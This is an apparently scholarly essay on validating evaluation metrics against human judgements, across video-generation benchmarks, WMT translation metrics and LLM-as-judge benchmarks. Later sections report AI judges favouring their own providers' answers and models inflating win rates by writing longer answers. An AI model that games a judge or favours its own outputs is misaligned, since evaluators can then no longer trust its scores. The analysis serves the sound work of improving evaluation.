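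Campbell and Fiske set out four conditions for such a table. The diagonal values should be clearly above zero, and each should be the highest in its row and column. A metric should correlate more with people's judgements of its own dimension than with the other metrics, which share its method. On the April leaderboard, the kinematic metric's correlation with people's judgements of its dimension would need to exceed 0.86, its correlation with the kinetic metric. Finally, the dimensions should be related in the same way whether people or metrics measure them.

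HumanScore's published figures are enough to answer part of the question without the full table. Suppose the anatomy metric correlates at 0.95 with human judgements of anatomy, and its win ratios rank the models as the leaderboard does. Since anatomy and kinetics correlate at only 0.22, the kinetic metric could correlate with those judgements at no more than 0.51. High correlations between metrics and their matching human judgements therefore imply discriminant validity when the metrics are nearly unrelated. For kinematics and kinetics, the same calculation gives a possible range of 0.66 to 0.98, so only the full table could show whether the metrics distinguish the two.

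This argument assumes that people answered a separate question about each tier, but the caption of the paper's correlation plot refers to "the overall human preference win ratio". If people gave only an overall preference, it could not correlate above 0.78 with both anatomy and kinetics, because those two are so weakly related. So either people judged the tiers separately, or the coefficients are not all close to 1.

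High values off the diagonal can also come from the human raters. Campbell and Fiske cite E. L. Thorndike's 1920 work on the halo effect, the tendency of one good impression to raise all of a person's ratings. Ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. Similarly, Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, found that a single underlying judgement accounted for about 65% of the variance in its ratings of chat models. Correlating the human win ratios for different dimensions would show whether instructions to judge only one dimension, like VBench's, prevent the halo effect.

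The full table requires no new data if annotators have already judged every dimension, but it does require enough models. Even with thirteen models, the 95% intervals for correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 overlap, so developers should resample the data and calculate an interval for the difference. They could also estimate each tier jointly from its two metrics, an approach similar to that of *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026), which applies Campbell and Fiske's logic to traits estimated from several indicators each.

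A more efficient approach would be to choose comparisons where a metric can't predict people's answers from general quality alone. Researchers could collect pairs of videos where VBench's aesthetic metric clearly favours one and HumanScore's kinematic metric clearly favours the other, then ask people in which video the joints move more naturally. If people agree with the kinematic metric, it is detecting something about joints that the aesthetic metric misses. Random pairs contain few of these disagreements when the models that make better-looking videos also produce more natural movement.

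### Motion capture, pose estimators and language models

Xiang and colleagues also tested the metrics on 100 motion-capture trials from 17 real people, in which markers on the body recorded the movement directly. The trials averaged 99.77% on HumanScore. But Xiang and colleagues had tuned the thresholds on the same trials so that real movement would not count as a fault, and a metric that gave everything full marks would have done slightly better on this test. Tuning on some of the people and testing on the rest would have been more informative. The recordings also bypass the pose estimator, so they can't show how well the metrics work on video.

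In April, 51 real clips from the internet scored 94.3 overall, against 91.1 for the best generative models. But on bone length, six of the thirteen models scored higher than the real people. Real bones do not change length during a squat, so the real clips must have lost points largely because of errors in the fitted skeletons. Among the highest bone-length scores, the metric may mainly measure how easily the pose estimator can read a video.

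A revision in November 2026 reports a wider gap, with scores of 96.2 for real videos and 92.6 for the best model. In it, Xiang and colleagues also stress-tested the score by adding random noise to the poses from the real videos. The score fell only to 94.4 at the highest noise level, still above every generative model's score, so random jitter doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. But a pose estimator may make more systematic mistakes on a distorted video, such as confusing the left leg with the right.

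Xiang and colleagues then changed the pose estimation, smoothing the original landmarks over time in one test and using a different estimator, PromptHMR, in another. The model rankings stayed identical, so they do not depend on the quirks of one tool. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this agreement is closer to reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, than to validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. Both estimators work from the same pixels, so blur could cause errors in both.

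Generating new videos changed the results more than changing the estimator did. Xiang and colleagues had three models generate videos for 12 of the prompts three times. Seedance averaged 92.0, Ray 90.2 and HunyuanVideo 87.7. Ray and HunyuanVideo changed places, and HunyuanVideo had shared first place in April. Xiang and colleagues therefore warn against strictly ranking models with similar scores.

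The November revision also compares HumanScore with two multimodal language models acting as judges. This comparison helps show whether the biomechanics are worth using, because fitting the skeleton takes about five seconds per frame on one graphics processor, or ten minutes for a 120-frame clip, and a language model that agreed with people equally well would be far simpler to use. The comparison is less useful for ruling out general quality as the explanation for HumanScore's agreement with people, because a language model can do badly for other reasons, such as failing to notice fast movements. VBench's subject consistency would provide a stronger test. If HumanScore's kinematic tier predicted people's judgements of joint movement clearly better than subject consistency did on the same comparisons, general quality could not be the whole explanation.

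## Machine translation: which systems are compared, and agreement on single outputs

Machine translation has the longest history of testing metrics. Every year, research teams submit translation systems to WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, and other teams submit metrics to score them. People also rate the translations, and since 2007 the organisers have measured how well each metric agrees with those ratings. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers have changed their main model-level measure three times.

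| Years | Main measure | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman's coefficient | Punishes a wrong order equally for close and distant systems |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson's coefficient | One very bad system can dominate it |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Treats a narrow preference like a certain one |
| From 2024 | Soft pairwise accuracy | Depends on how many judgements people made |

WMT's annotators mostly rate translations instead of choosing between them, so a system's human score is an average rating rather than a win ratio. The rest of the procedure and most of its problems are the same as for generated video.

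### Two bad systems out of 22

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 WMT results, including those for BLEU, the field's standard metric since 2002. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Across 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the human ratings. Without the two systems that were far worse than the rest, the correlation was 0.81.

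YiSi-2, a metric that compares the meaning of a translation directly with the source sentence, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but this fell to −0.01 when one terrible system was removed. The metric could separate that system from the others, but its scores gave no information about how the others ranked.

| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
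| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

The outliers also hid differences between metrics. With all 22 systems included, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1, which compares a translation's meaning with that of a reference. Without the two bad systems, the gap between the two metrics was clear.

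In the last two rows, removing the outlier raises the correlation. Most metrics scored the bad Gujarati–English system too high, and leaving it out hides that error. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

To decide which systems are outliers, they use the human scores s alone:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|),

z = (s − median(s))/MAD.

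MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and a system is an outlier if its z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. An outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, but it hardly changes a median. The rule does not use the metric's scores because a system with an odd combination of human and metric scores may be one that the metric got wrong.

In a small study, the rule can miss a system that has a large effect on the correlation. In the earlier example with four models and sixty comparisons, including model D raised Pearson's coefficient from 0.38 to 0.92. Its human win ratio of 0.217 gives a z of only −1.6, so the rule would keep it. With so few models, it is more informative to leave out each one in turn and report how much the coefficient changes.

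Win ratios somewhat limit how much an outlier can inflate the correlation, since no model can score below 0, but they don't prevent it. If one of ten models loses every comparison, according to both people and the metric, the other nine average 0.556. If those nine win ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both the human and metric results, and the two sets are uncorrelated, Pearson's coefficient over all ten models is still about 0.93.

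In 2019, WMT's organisers found that for seven of 18 language pairs, metrics' correlations with human judgements fell towards zero or below as the comparison narrowed to the best four systems, suggesting that metrics failed on good translations. Mathur and colleagues checked this by sliding a window of four systems along the human ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups shared three systems. They concluded that samples this small could not settle whether metrics get worse on good systems. VBench and AVBench also compare four systems each.

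### VBVR-Bench and a wide spread of quality

A high coefficient is easy to get when the models in a pool are far apart, even if none is an outlier. VBVR-Bench, from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), is an example. It tests whether video models can solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In one task, a coloured dot has to cross a maze, pick up a key and reach the door of the same colour. A program tracks the dot and awards 30% of the score for moving, 35% for the key, 25% for the door and 10% for doing things in the right order.

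The human study compared nine models on 500 puzzles, with 36 pairs of models per puzzle. The developers treated ties and contradictory labels the same way MBench's developers did. They report Spearman coefficients above 0.9 both for 50 tasks of the kinds in their training data and for 50 new kinds. Coefficients this high are unlikely to be due to chance with nine models.

| Model | Overall score | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
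|---|---|---|---|
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.685 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.523 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.531 | 0.429 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | 0.403 | 0.392 | 0.414 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.369 | 0.408 | 0.330 |
| LTX-2 | 0.313 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.262 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.265 |

The best model, the developers' own version of Wan2.2 trained on their puzzles, scores two and a half times as high as the worst. Most people who watched the videos would probably rank the models in roughly the right order without instructions, and so would many mediocre metrics.

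With nine models and no ties, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − Σd²/120. A metric that swapped first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth and seventh with eighth would still get 0.933. So would one that reversed the order of the best three models and ranked the rest correctly, though its coefficient over the best four alone would be 0.2. A coefficient above 0.9 therefore does not rule out such errors, though I'm not suggesting VBVR-Bench makes them, since the gaps between the top models are wide.

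The metric ranks close models inconsistently. Kling 2.6 trails Wan2.2 by 0.004 on familiar tasks and leads it by 0.001 on new ones, and CogVideoX-1.5 and HunyuanVideo also switch order. These close pairs barely affect the coefficient. The coefficient is good evidence that VBVR-Bench can distinguish a model that solves many puzzles from one that solves few, but, as with VBench's newer models, it is little evidence of how well the benchmark ranks close rivals.

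### Counting correctly ordered pairs

Developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, such as the one they have and the one that might replace it. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore proposed to count how often a metric makes the right choice:

pairwise accuracy = pairs that people and the metric put in the same order / all pairs.

Without ties, this accuracy is Kendall's τ on another scale, since τ = 2 × accuracy − 1. In the four-model example, the τ of 0.67 becomes an accuracy of 0.83, which is easier to interpret.

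The Microsoft team had 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. They sorted pairs of systems by how clearly the human ratings distinguished them, using the p-value of the difference. The table compares BLEU with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. The first row follows from the team's other figures.

| How clearly people separated the two systems | Pairs | COMET | BLEU |
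|---|---|---|---|
| Not clearly (p above 0.05) | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |
| Clearly (p from 0.05 to 0.001) | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Very clearly (p below 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |

Almost any metric does well when the systems differ greatly in quality. BLEU's weakness shows in the second row, where it contradicted statistically significant human preferences a quarter of the time. In the first row, some of the apparent mistakes may be chance errors in the human ratings, so even a perfect metric would not reach 100%.

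An accuracy of 83% therefore means little without a description of the pairs. Counting pairs prevents one terrible system from dominating the result because its score is far below the others, but easy pairs still raise accuracy. Suppose a metric correctly orders 27 of the 45 pairs among ten systems, or 60%. Adding two obviously bad systems, one worse than the other, creates 21 more pairs. If the metric orders all 21 correctly, its accuracy rises to 73%, although it is no better at ordering the original ten systems.

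Small differences in metric scores also predicted human judgments poorly in the 2019 WMT data. Most published papers reported improvements of one or two BLEU points, but Mathur and colleagues found that people saw a real improvement in only about half of such cases.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy gives full credit or none, even if people could hardly separate the two systems. Thompson and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no count with a comparison of p-values:

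SPA = average over all pairs of 1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|.

For systems i and j, pʰ is the one-sided p-value for i being better according to people, and pᵐ is the same according to the metric. Each is calculated by randomly shuffling which system produced which translation of each sentence, and counting how often i's advantage over j is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that j is, and 0.5 means that the data don't show which is better.

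The same idea works for pairwise choices if the p-values come from a sign test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would give at least this many wins. With ties left out, the test gives these results for the four-model example.

| Pair | pʰ | pᵐ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| A–C | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| A–D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| B–C | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
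| B–D | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| C–D | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.86, slightly above the plain accuracy of 0.83. The metric orders A and B wrongly but still gets some credit, because people preferred A by only five to two. If they had preferred it by nine to one, the credit would have been 0.07.

Soft accuracy can also distinguish metrics that plain accuracy scores as tied. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so plain accuracy has only 92 possible values, and on WMT's 2022 English–German data the 21 metrics took 11 of those values. Four models form six pairs, which allows seven values. Across six WMT datasets, soft accuracy yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics than plain accuracy did. It was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues left out some of the translation systems.

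The p-values depend on the amount of data. With enough judgements, nearly all approach 0 or 1, and soft accuracy becomes plain accuracy. Two studies of the same metric can therefore get different results because one collected more votes. The measure also penalizes a metric whose results are more certain than people's. This is reasonable if the metric is overconfident, but it would be wrong for MBench's foot-floating metric if that metric detects what people miss.

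### Equal win ratios, different verdicts

All of these measures use totals for each model. In the four-model example, the totals are consistent with people and the metric agreeing on anywhere from 18 to 44 of the 60 comparisons. The pairing of C and D shows why. People gave C six wins, two ties and two losses, while the metric gave C seven wins and three losses, so C's win ratio in this pairing is 0.7 on both lists.

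Instance-level agreement is highest when the metric's seven wins include all six human wins and its three losses include both human losses. The metric and people then agree on eight of the ten comparisons, all but the two human ties. Agreement is lowest when the metric's three losses all fall on comparisons that people judged C to have won. The metric then matches people only on the other three human wins, so they agree on three of the ten. If the metric's verdicts were independent of people's, they would agree on 4.8 of the ten on average.

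Researchers have to calculate the true figure from the individual comparisons, which they must already have collected. The figure matters when someone uses the metric on single outputs, for instance to choose the best of several videos or remove bad ones from a dataset.

### Ties between single outputs

Instance-level agreement requires a rule for ties, and WMT changed its rule repeatedly. Ties became more important as translation improved. In WMT's later studies, professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a translation with no errors scored 0. In the English–German data from 2022, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text had equal scores, and 40% were ties between two error-free translations.

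Metrics differ widely in how often they give both translations in a pair the same score. On those data, COMET-22 tied 1.3% of the pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts a language model for a score, tied 69.6% because the language model used only a few different numbers.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show that some of the usual versions of Kendall's coefficient ignore ties, others count a metric's ties as mistakes, and none gives credit for correctly predicting a tie. In their example, people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. The second is wrong about six, because it gives different scores to translations that people scored equally. Yet the version of Kendall's coefficient that WMT used in 2013 gives the first metric 0.78 and the second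 a perfect 1.

A metric's developers could also exploit the rules. If a metric gave all the translations of a sentence the same score, Kendall's coefficient was undefined, and WMT left that sentence out of the average. Developers could thus improve a metric's result by having it tie all the translations of a sentence when they were hard to judge. With the version that counted ties as mistakes, they could instead improve the result by breaking ties at random. This raised the coefficient of MaTESe, another metric with few distinct scores, from −0.46 to about 0.15.

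Deutsch and colleagues propose treating each pair as a question with three possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. The measure is the share of right answers:

three-way accuracy = (C + T)/all pairs,

where C is the number of pairs that people and the metric put in the same order and T is the number that both tie. In the example it gives the first metric 0.93 and the second 0.60.

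This measure penalizes a metric that almost never ties, because the metric misses the human ties. Tie calibration corrects this by choosing a threshold ε and treating two scores as equal if they differ by no more than ε. It tries every score difference in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose four translations, P, Q, R and S, get metric scores of 0.91, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.81. People find no errors in P, Q and R, and a serious error in S. Of the six pairs, the three among P, Q and R should therefore be ties, and S should lose the other three.

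| Threshold ε | Pairs that the metric now ties | Right answers out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3 |
| 0.02 | P–Q | 4 |
| 0.03 | P–Q, R–S | 3 |
| 0.05 | P–Q, R–S, Q–R | 4 |
| 0.07 | P–Q, R–S, Q–R, P–R | 5 |
| 0.08 | All except P–S | 4 |
| 0.10 | All | 3 |

Calibration sets the threshold at 0.07, which is too large for the metric to distinguish R from S. A threshold small enough to distinguish them would also separate translations that people consider equal.

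The choice of measure changed WMT's 2022 ranking. GEMBA-GPT-4 was first of 18 under one version of Kendall's coefficient and 15th under another. Under calibrated three-way accuracy it was sixth, and MetricX, a neural metric from Google, was first.

MetricX's accuracy was 0.605, and a metric that called every pair a tie would have scored 0.534, the human tie rate. Calibration can always choose a threshold so large that every pair ties, so no calibrated metric can score below that rate. Readers need the human tie rate alongside a calibrated accuracy to tell how much the metric contributed.

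Thresholds don't always carry over to new data either. For the metric BLEURT, a threshold chosen on one year's English–German data worked about as well on the next year's. The Chinese–English threshold did not, perhaps because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold on the test data itself, which they consider fair for ranking metrics. Benchmark builders who want to know how well their metric will do in use should choose the threshold on some of their prompts and measure accuracy on the rest.

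### WMT's results in 2025

The 2025 WMT shared task used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and calibrated three-way accuracy for single outputs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy, systems | Calibrated accuracy, single outputs |
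|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Baseline that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1, a general language model with a simple prompt, shared first place for ranking systems but came 18th on single outputs. YiSi-1 was first on single outputs and fourth on systems. chrF, which only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference, came second on single outputs. The organisers found this surprising, since trained metrics had done better in recent years. They give harder and longer source texts, fewer texts per language and a wider range of languages as possible reasons. The new measure was not the cause, since going back to plain pairwise accuracy hardly changed the ranking of the metrics on systems.

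The baseline in the last row never sees the translations, so it must give every translation of a text the same score, and its 0.193 is roughly the human tie rate. At that rate, a metric that never tied and guessed at random would get about 0.40. Claude 4 is below that, though its judgement may not have been worse than guessing. If it gave many translations the same round number, as the language models in the 2022 data did, it lost every pair that it tied and people didn't. Calibration can't fix this, because it can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break existing ones.

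Coarse scores may therefore explain part of the gap between the two columns. Asking a language model for finer scores, or averaging several of its answers, would show how large that part is.

The task description for the following year, WMT (2026), makes detecting error-free passages a separate task. WMT annotators also see three outputs at once while scoring each from 0 to 100, which makes rating more like direct comparison.

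### When averaging removes the errors

GPT-4.1's results suggest that low instance-level agreement is not enough reason to reject a metric. If the metric's errors are random, they cancel out over many outputs, and it can still rank systems well.

A metric can be useless for choosing the better of two videos and still be excellent for choosing the better model, given enough prompts. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60% of prompts, and a metric scores X higher on 55% of prompts, regardless of which video people preferred. The metric and people agree on 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51%, of single comparisons, which is barely better than chance. But the metric puts X ahead about 84% of the time over 100 independent prompts, and about 99.9% of the time over 1,000.

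Averaging fails when the errors favour a particular model. If the same metric is slightly biased towards Y's style, so that it scores X higher on only 48% of prompts, it will rank the two models wrongly about 90% of the time over 1,000 prompts, and almost always over 10,000.

VBench's temporal style metric made such an error when it scored CogVideo far lower than people did. Each model had about 1,500 comparisons, so chance can't explain the gap. People also ranked CogVideo last, so the error didn't change its rank, but the same error would have moved a model in the middle to the bottom.

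Until about 2012, some of the strongest translation systems at WMT followed hand-written rules instead of learning from data. BLEU tended to score them low, and Mathur and colleagues suggest that this may explain its poor correlations with human judgments in most of those years. Using several metrics together doesn't necessarily help. When the same team compared five metrics' wrong decisions on pairs of systems, more than half of each metric's errors were ones the other four also made.

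A metric's errors also stop being random when a translation system uses the metric to choose its output. Such a system produces many candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest score. Sometimes that candidate scores highest because the metric overrates it, so the errors favour the system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may be biased towards such systems and that the human ranking will replace it. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the metrics' results on a subset of systems to examine the effect of systems optimised for metric scores. On this subset, COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77.

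## Chat model evaluators: ranking models, judging answers and withstanding optimisation

Some translation systems use a metric to choose their output, which inflates their scores on that metric. The problem is worse for chat models, because developers can train them on a metric's scores and have commercial reasons to want high scores. The metric is usually another chat model, called a judge, which scores an answer or picks the better of two.

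Developers of chat benchmarks mostly correlate the judge's ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on visitors' votes, instead of running their own human study. The judge and the visitors usually evaluate different answers, so nobody can calculate instance-level agreement between them.

### Removing the preference for long answers

AlpacaEval compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the win rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena over 38 models.

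Yet a model could change its win rate substantially by writing longer or shorter answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above GPT-4's 23.6%. The correlation did not reflect this effect because it included each model only once, in its usual style.

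AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for answer length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

To remove the preference, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

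P(model wins) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(Δ) + D).

M is the general difference in quality between the model and GPT-4 Turbo. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. Setting Δ to zero in the fitted regression estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

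If φ is 0.8 and a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival's, the length term is 0.61, which raises the model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 65%. Deleting the term returns the chance to 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% for the concise version to 51.6% for the detailed one, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. The rise could still be due to chance, since its bootstrap p-value was 0.07. The effect on individual models was larger. For example, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, gained 20 places.

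The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, although a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more. The correction also leaves some room for manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested answer length.

### Separability and agreement with confidence

A benchmark can rank models in roughly the right order and still be too noisy to distinguish most of them. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures that account for this noise and used them to test their own benchmark, Arena-Hard. It has 500 demanding prompts, which a language model helped select from 200,000 written by Chatbot Arena users. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4, then repeats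 the comparison with the order swapped.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This test is strict because the intervals of two independent, equally precise scores stop overlapping only when the p-value of their difference falls to about 0.006.

Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark with the human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the votes both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate them. The measure is the average score over pairs. The table gives the results for 20 leading models of early 2024.

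| Benchmark | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

MT-Bench, an older benchmark with 80 questions, has nearly the same Spearman coefficient as the other two but separates fewer than a quarter of the pairs. A developer using it to choose between two good models would usually get no clear answer.

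The agreement figures do not quite follow the published definition. A pair of models that the benchmark cannot separate counts as 0, so an average over all pairs could not exceed the separability, but the reported averages for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench do. They probably leave out pairs that the human votes could not separate. If so, they are still a useful measure of how reliably the benchmark reproduces the differences that people clearly see.

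High separability alone does not show that a judge is right, because a judge with a consistent bias produces narrow confidence intervals around the wrong scores. When Li, Chiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard still separated 84% of model pairs, but the Spearman correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.77. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, it separated 82% and the correlation was 0.71.

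The choice of models and human ranking also affects these correlations. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.98 over Dubois and colleagues' 38 models and 0.92 over these 20. Arena-Hard's headline figure is a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, calculated after adjusting both the judge's choices and the human votes for length and formatting. The correlation with the unadjusted votes is 93.2%.

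### Forty-eight judges as rankers of systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges to score the answers of 63 chat systems to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, producing about 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. The paper then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with Chatbot Arena's.

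The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.83, meaning it ordered 91.5% of the pairs as people did. A reward model about a ninth of its size reached 0.82. For language models, the prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score, either from 0 to 100 or in words from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally worked better than asking for a comparison with one fixed opponent. Shah and colleagues found that people did better at comparing than at scoring, but the weaker results for comparison here may come from the fixed opponent rather than from comparison itself.

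Judges that did better on single answers did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the answer that people preferred, and the judges came out in a different order. Part of the difference may come from differences in the prompts, or from reward models that their developers had tuned to RewardBench. But the orders would probably differ anyway, because accuracy on single answers measures how many errors a judge makes, while a ranking depends on which systems those errors favour.

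Two further measures describe the judges' behaviour. The first, decisiveness, compares a judge's win rate for each pair of systems with the human one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, tended to give more than 0.9 where people gave 0.8. Gera and colleagues fit a cumulative beta distribution with two equal parameters, α, to each judge's win rates. An α of 1 leaves the human win rates unchanged, and a higher α pushes them towards 0 and 1. With α = 2 the curve is 3x² − 2x³, so a human win rate of 0.6 becomes 0.65 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.90.

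Decisiveness does not change which system wins, and it lets a judge tell two systems apart with fewer prompts. A decisive judge may be more consistent than the many human voters, whose different tastes pull their win rates towards one half. It may also be relying on some superficial mark of a strong system. Gera and colleagues could not determine which explanation was correct.

The second measure, bias, is how much a judge's win rates for a system exceed the human win rates, averaged over the system's opponents and corrected for decisiveness. The spread of a judge's biases across all systems shows how unevenly it treats them. Judges with a wider spread ranked systems worse (r = −0.56), and more decisive judges ranked them better (r = 0.55).

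Many of the biases were common to most judges, so combining judges would not remove them. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. This version of GPT-4 gives short answers and gained 20 places from AlpacaEval's length correction, so a shared preference for long answers may explain part of its low rank.

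### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges do not reliably rank models as people do either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge the answers behind 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, covering nine systems from 2025. Unlike the earlier studies, theirs compares judges and people on the same answers. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the median Kendall coefficient would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

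The table's last two columns show how much higher a judge scored a provider's systems than voters did, on a scale where a win is 1 and a tie is 0.5.

| Judge | Kendall coefficient with human ranking | Its own provider's systems | Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.89 | +0.155 | −0.110 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.89 | −0.104 | −0.104 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.67 | +0.072 | +0.072 |
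| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.67 | +0.101 | +0.101 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.17 | −0.074 | +0.245 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own provider more than any other judge did, yet it tied for the highest correlation. Voters ranked Google's two systems first and fourth, so favouring them could change the order very little. Voters ranked Anthropic's three systems last, and the judges that overrated those systems have the lowest correlations. If people had preferred Anthropic's systems, the ranking of the judges could have been very different.

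A judge's correlation with human preferences may not reveal favouritism if people also like the models it favours. The human study in *T2AV-Compass* may have this problem, because Google made both the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Veo-3.1, the system that the judge and people ranked first.

More verdicts did not correct the biased judges. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs where voters clearly preferred one system, using only 25 verdicts. Opus failed on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result. Voters can be wrong about which answer is better, but a benchmark that claims to predict human preferences has to match them.

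Other studies mostly confirm that judges favour their own responses or those of related models. In September 2026 Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, that analysis used twelve judges, and even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in judges that accept images as well as text, and preferences within the Qwen family in nine of twelve combinations.

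A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mostly on subjective tasks, where this is hard to rule out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, controls for this by holding the answer fixed and comparing how different judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

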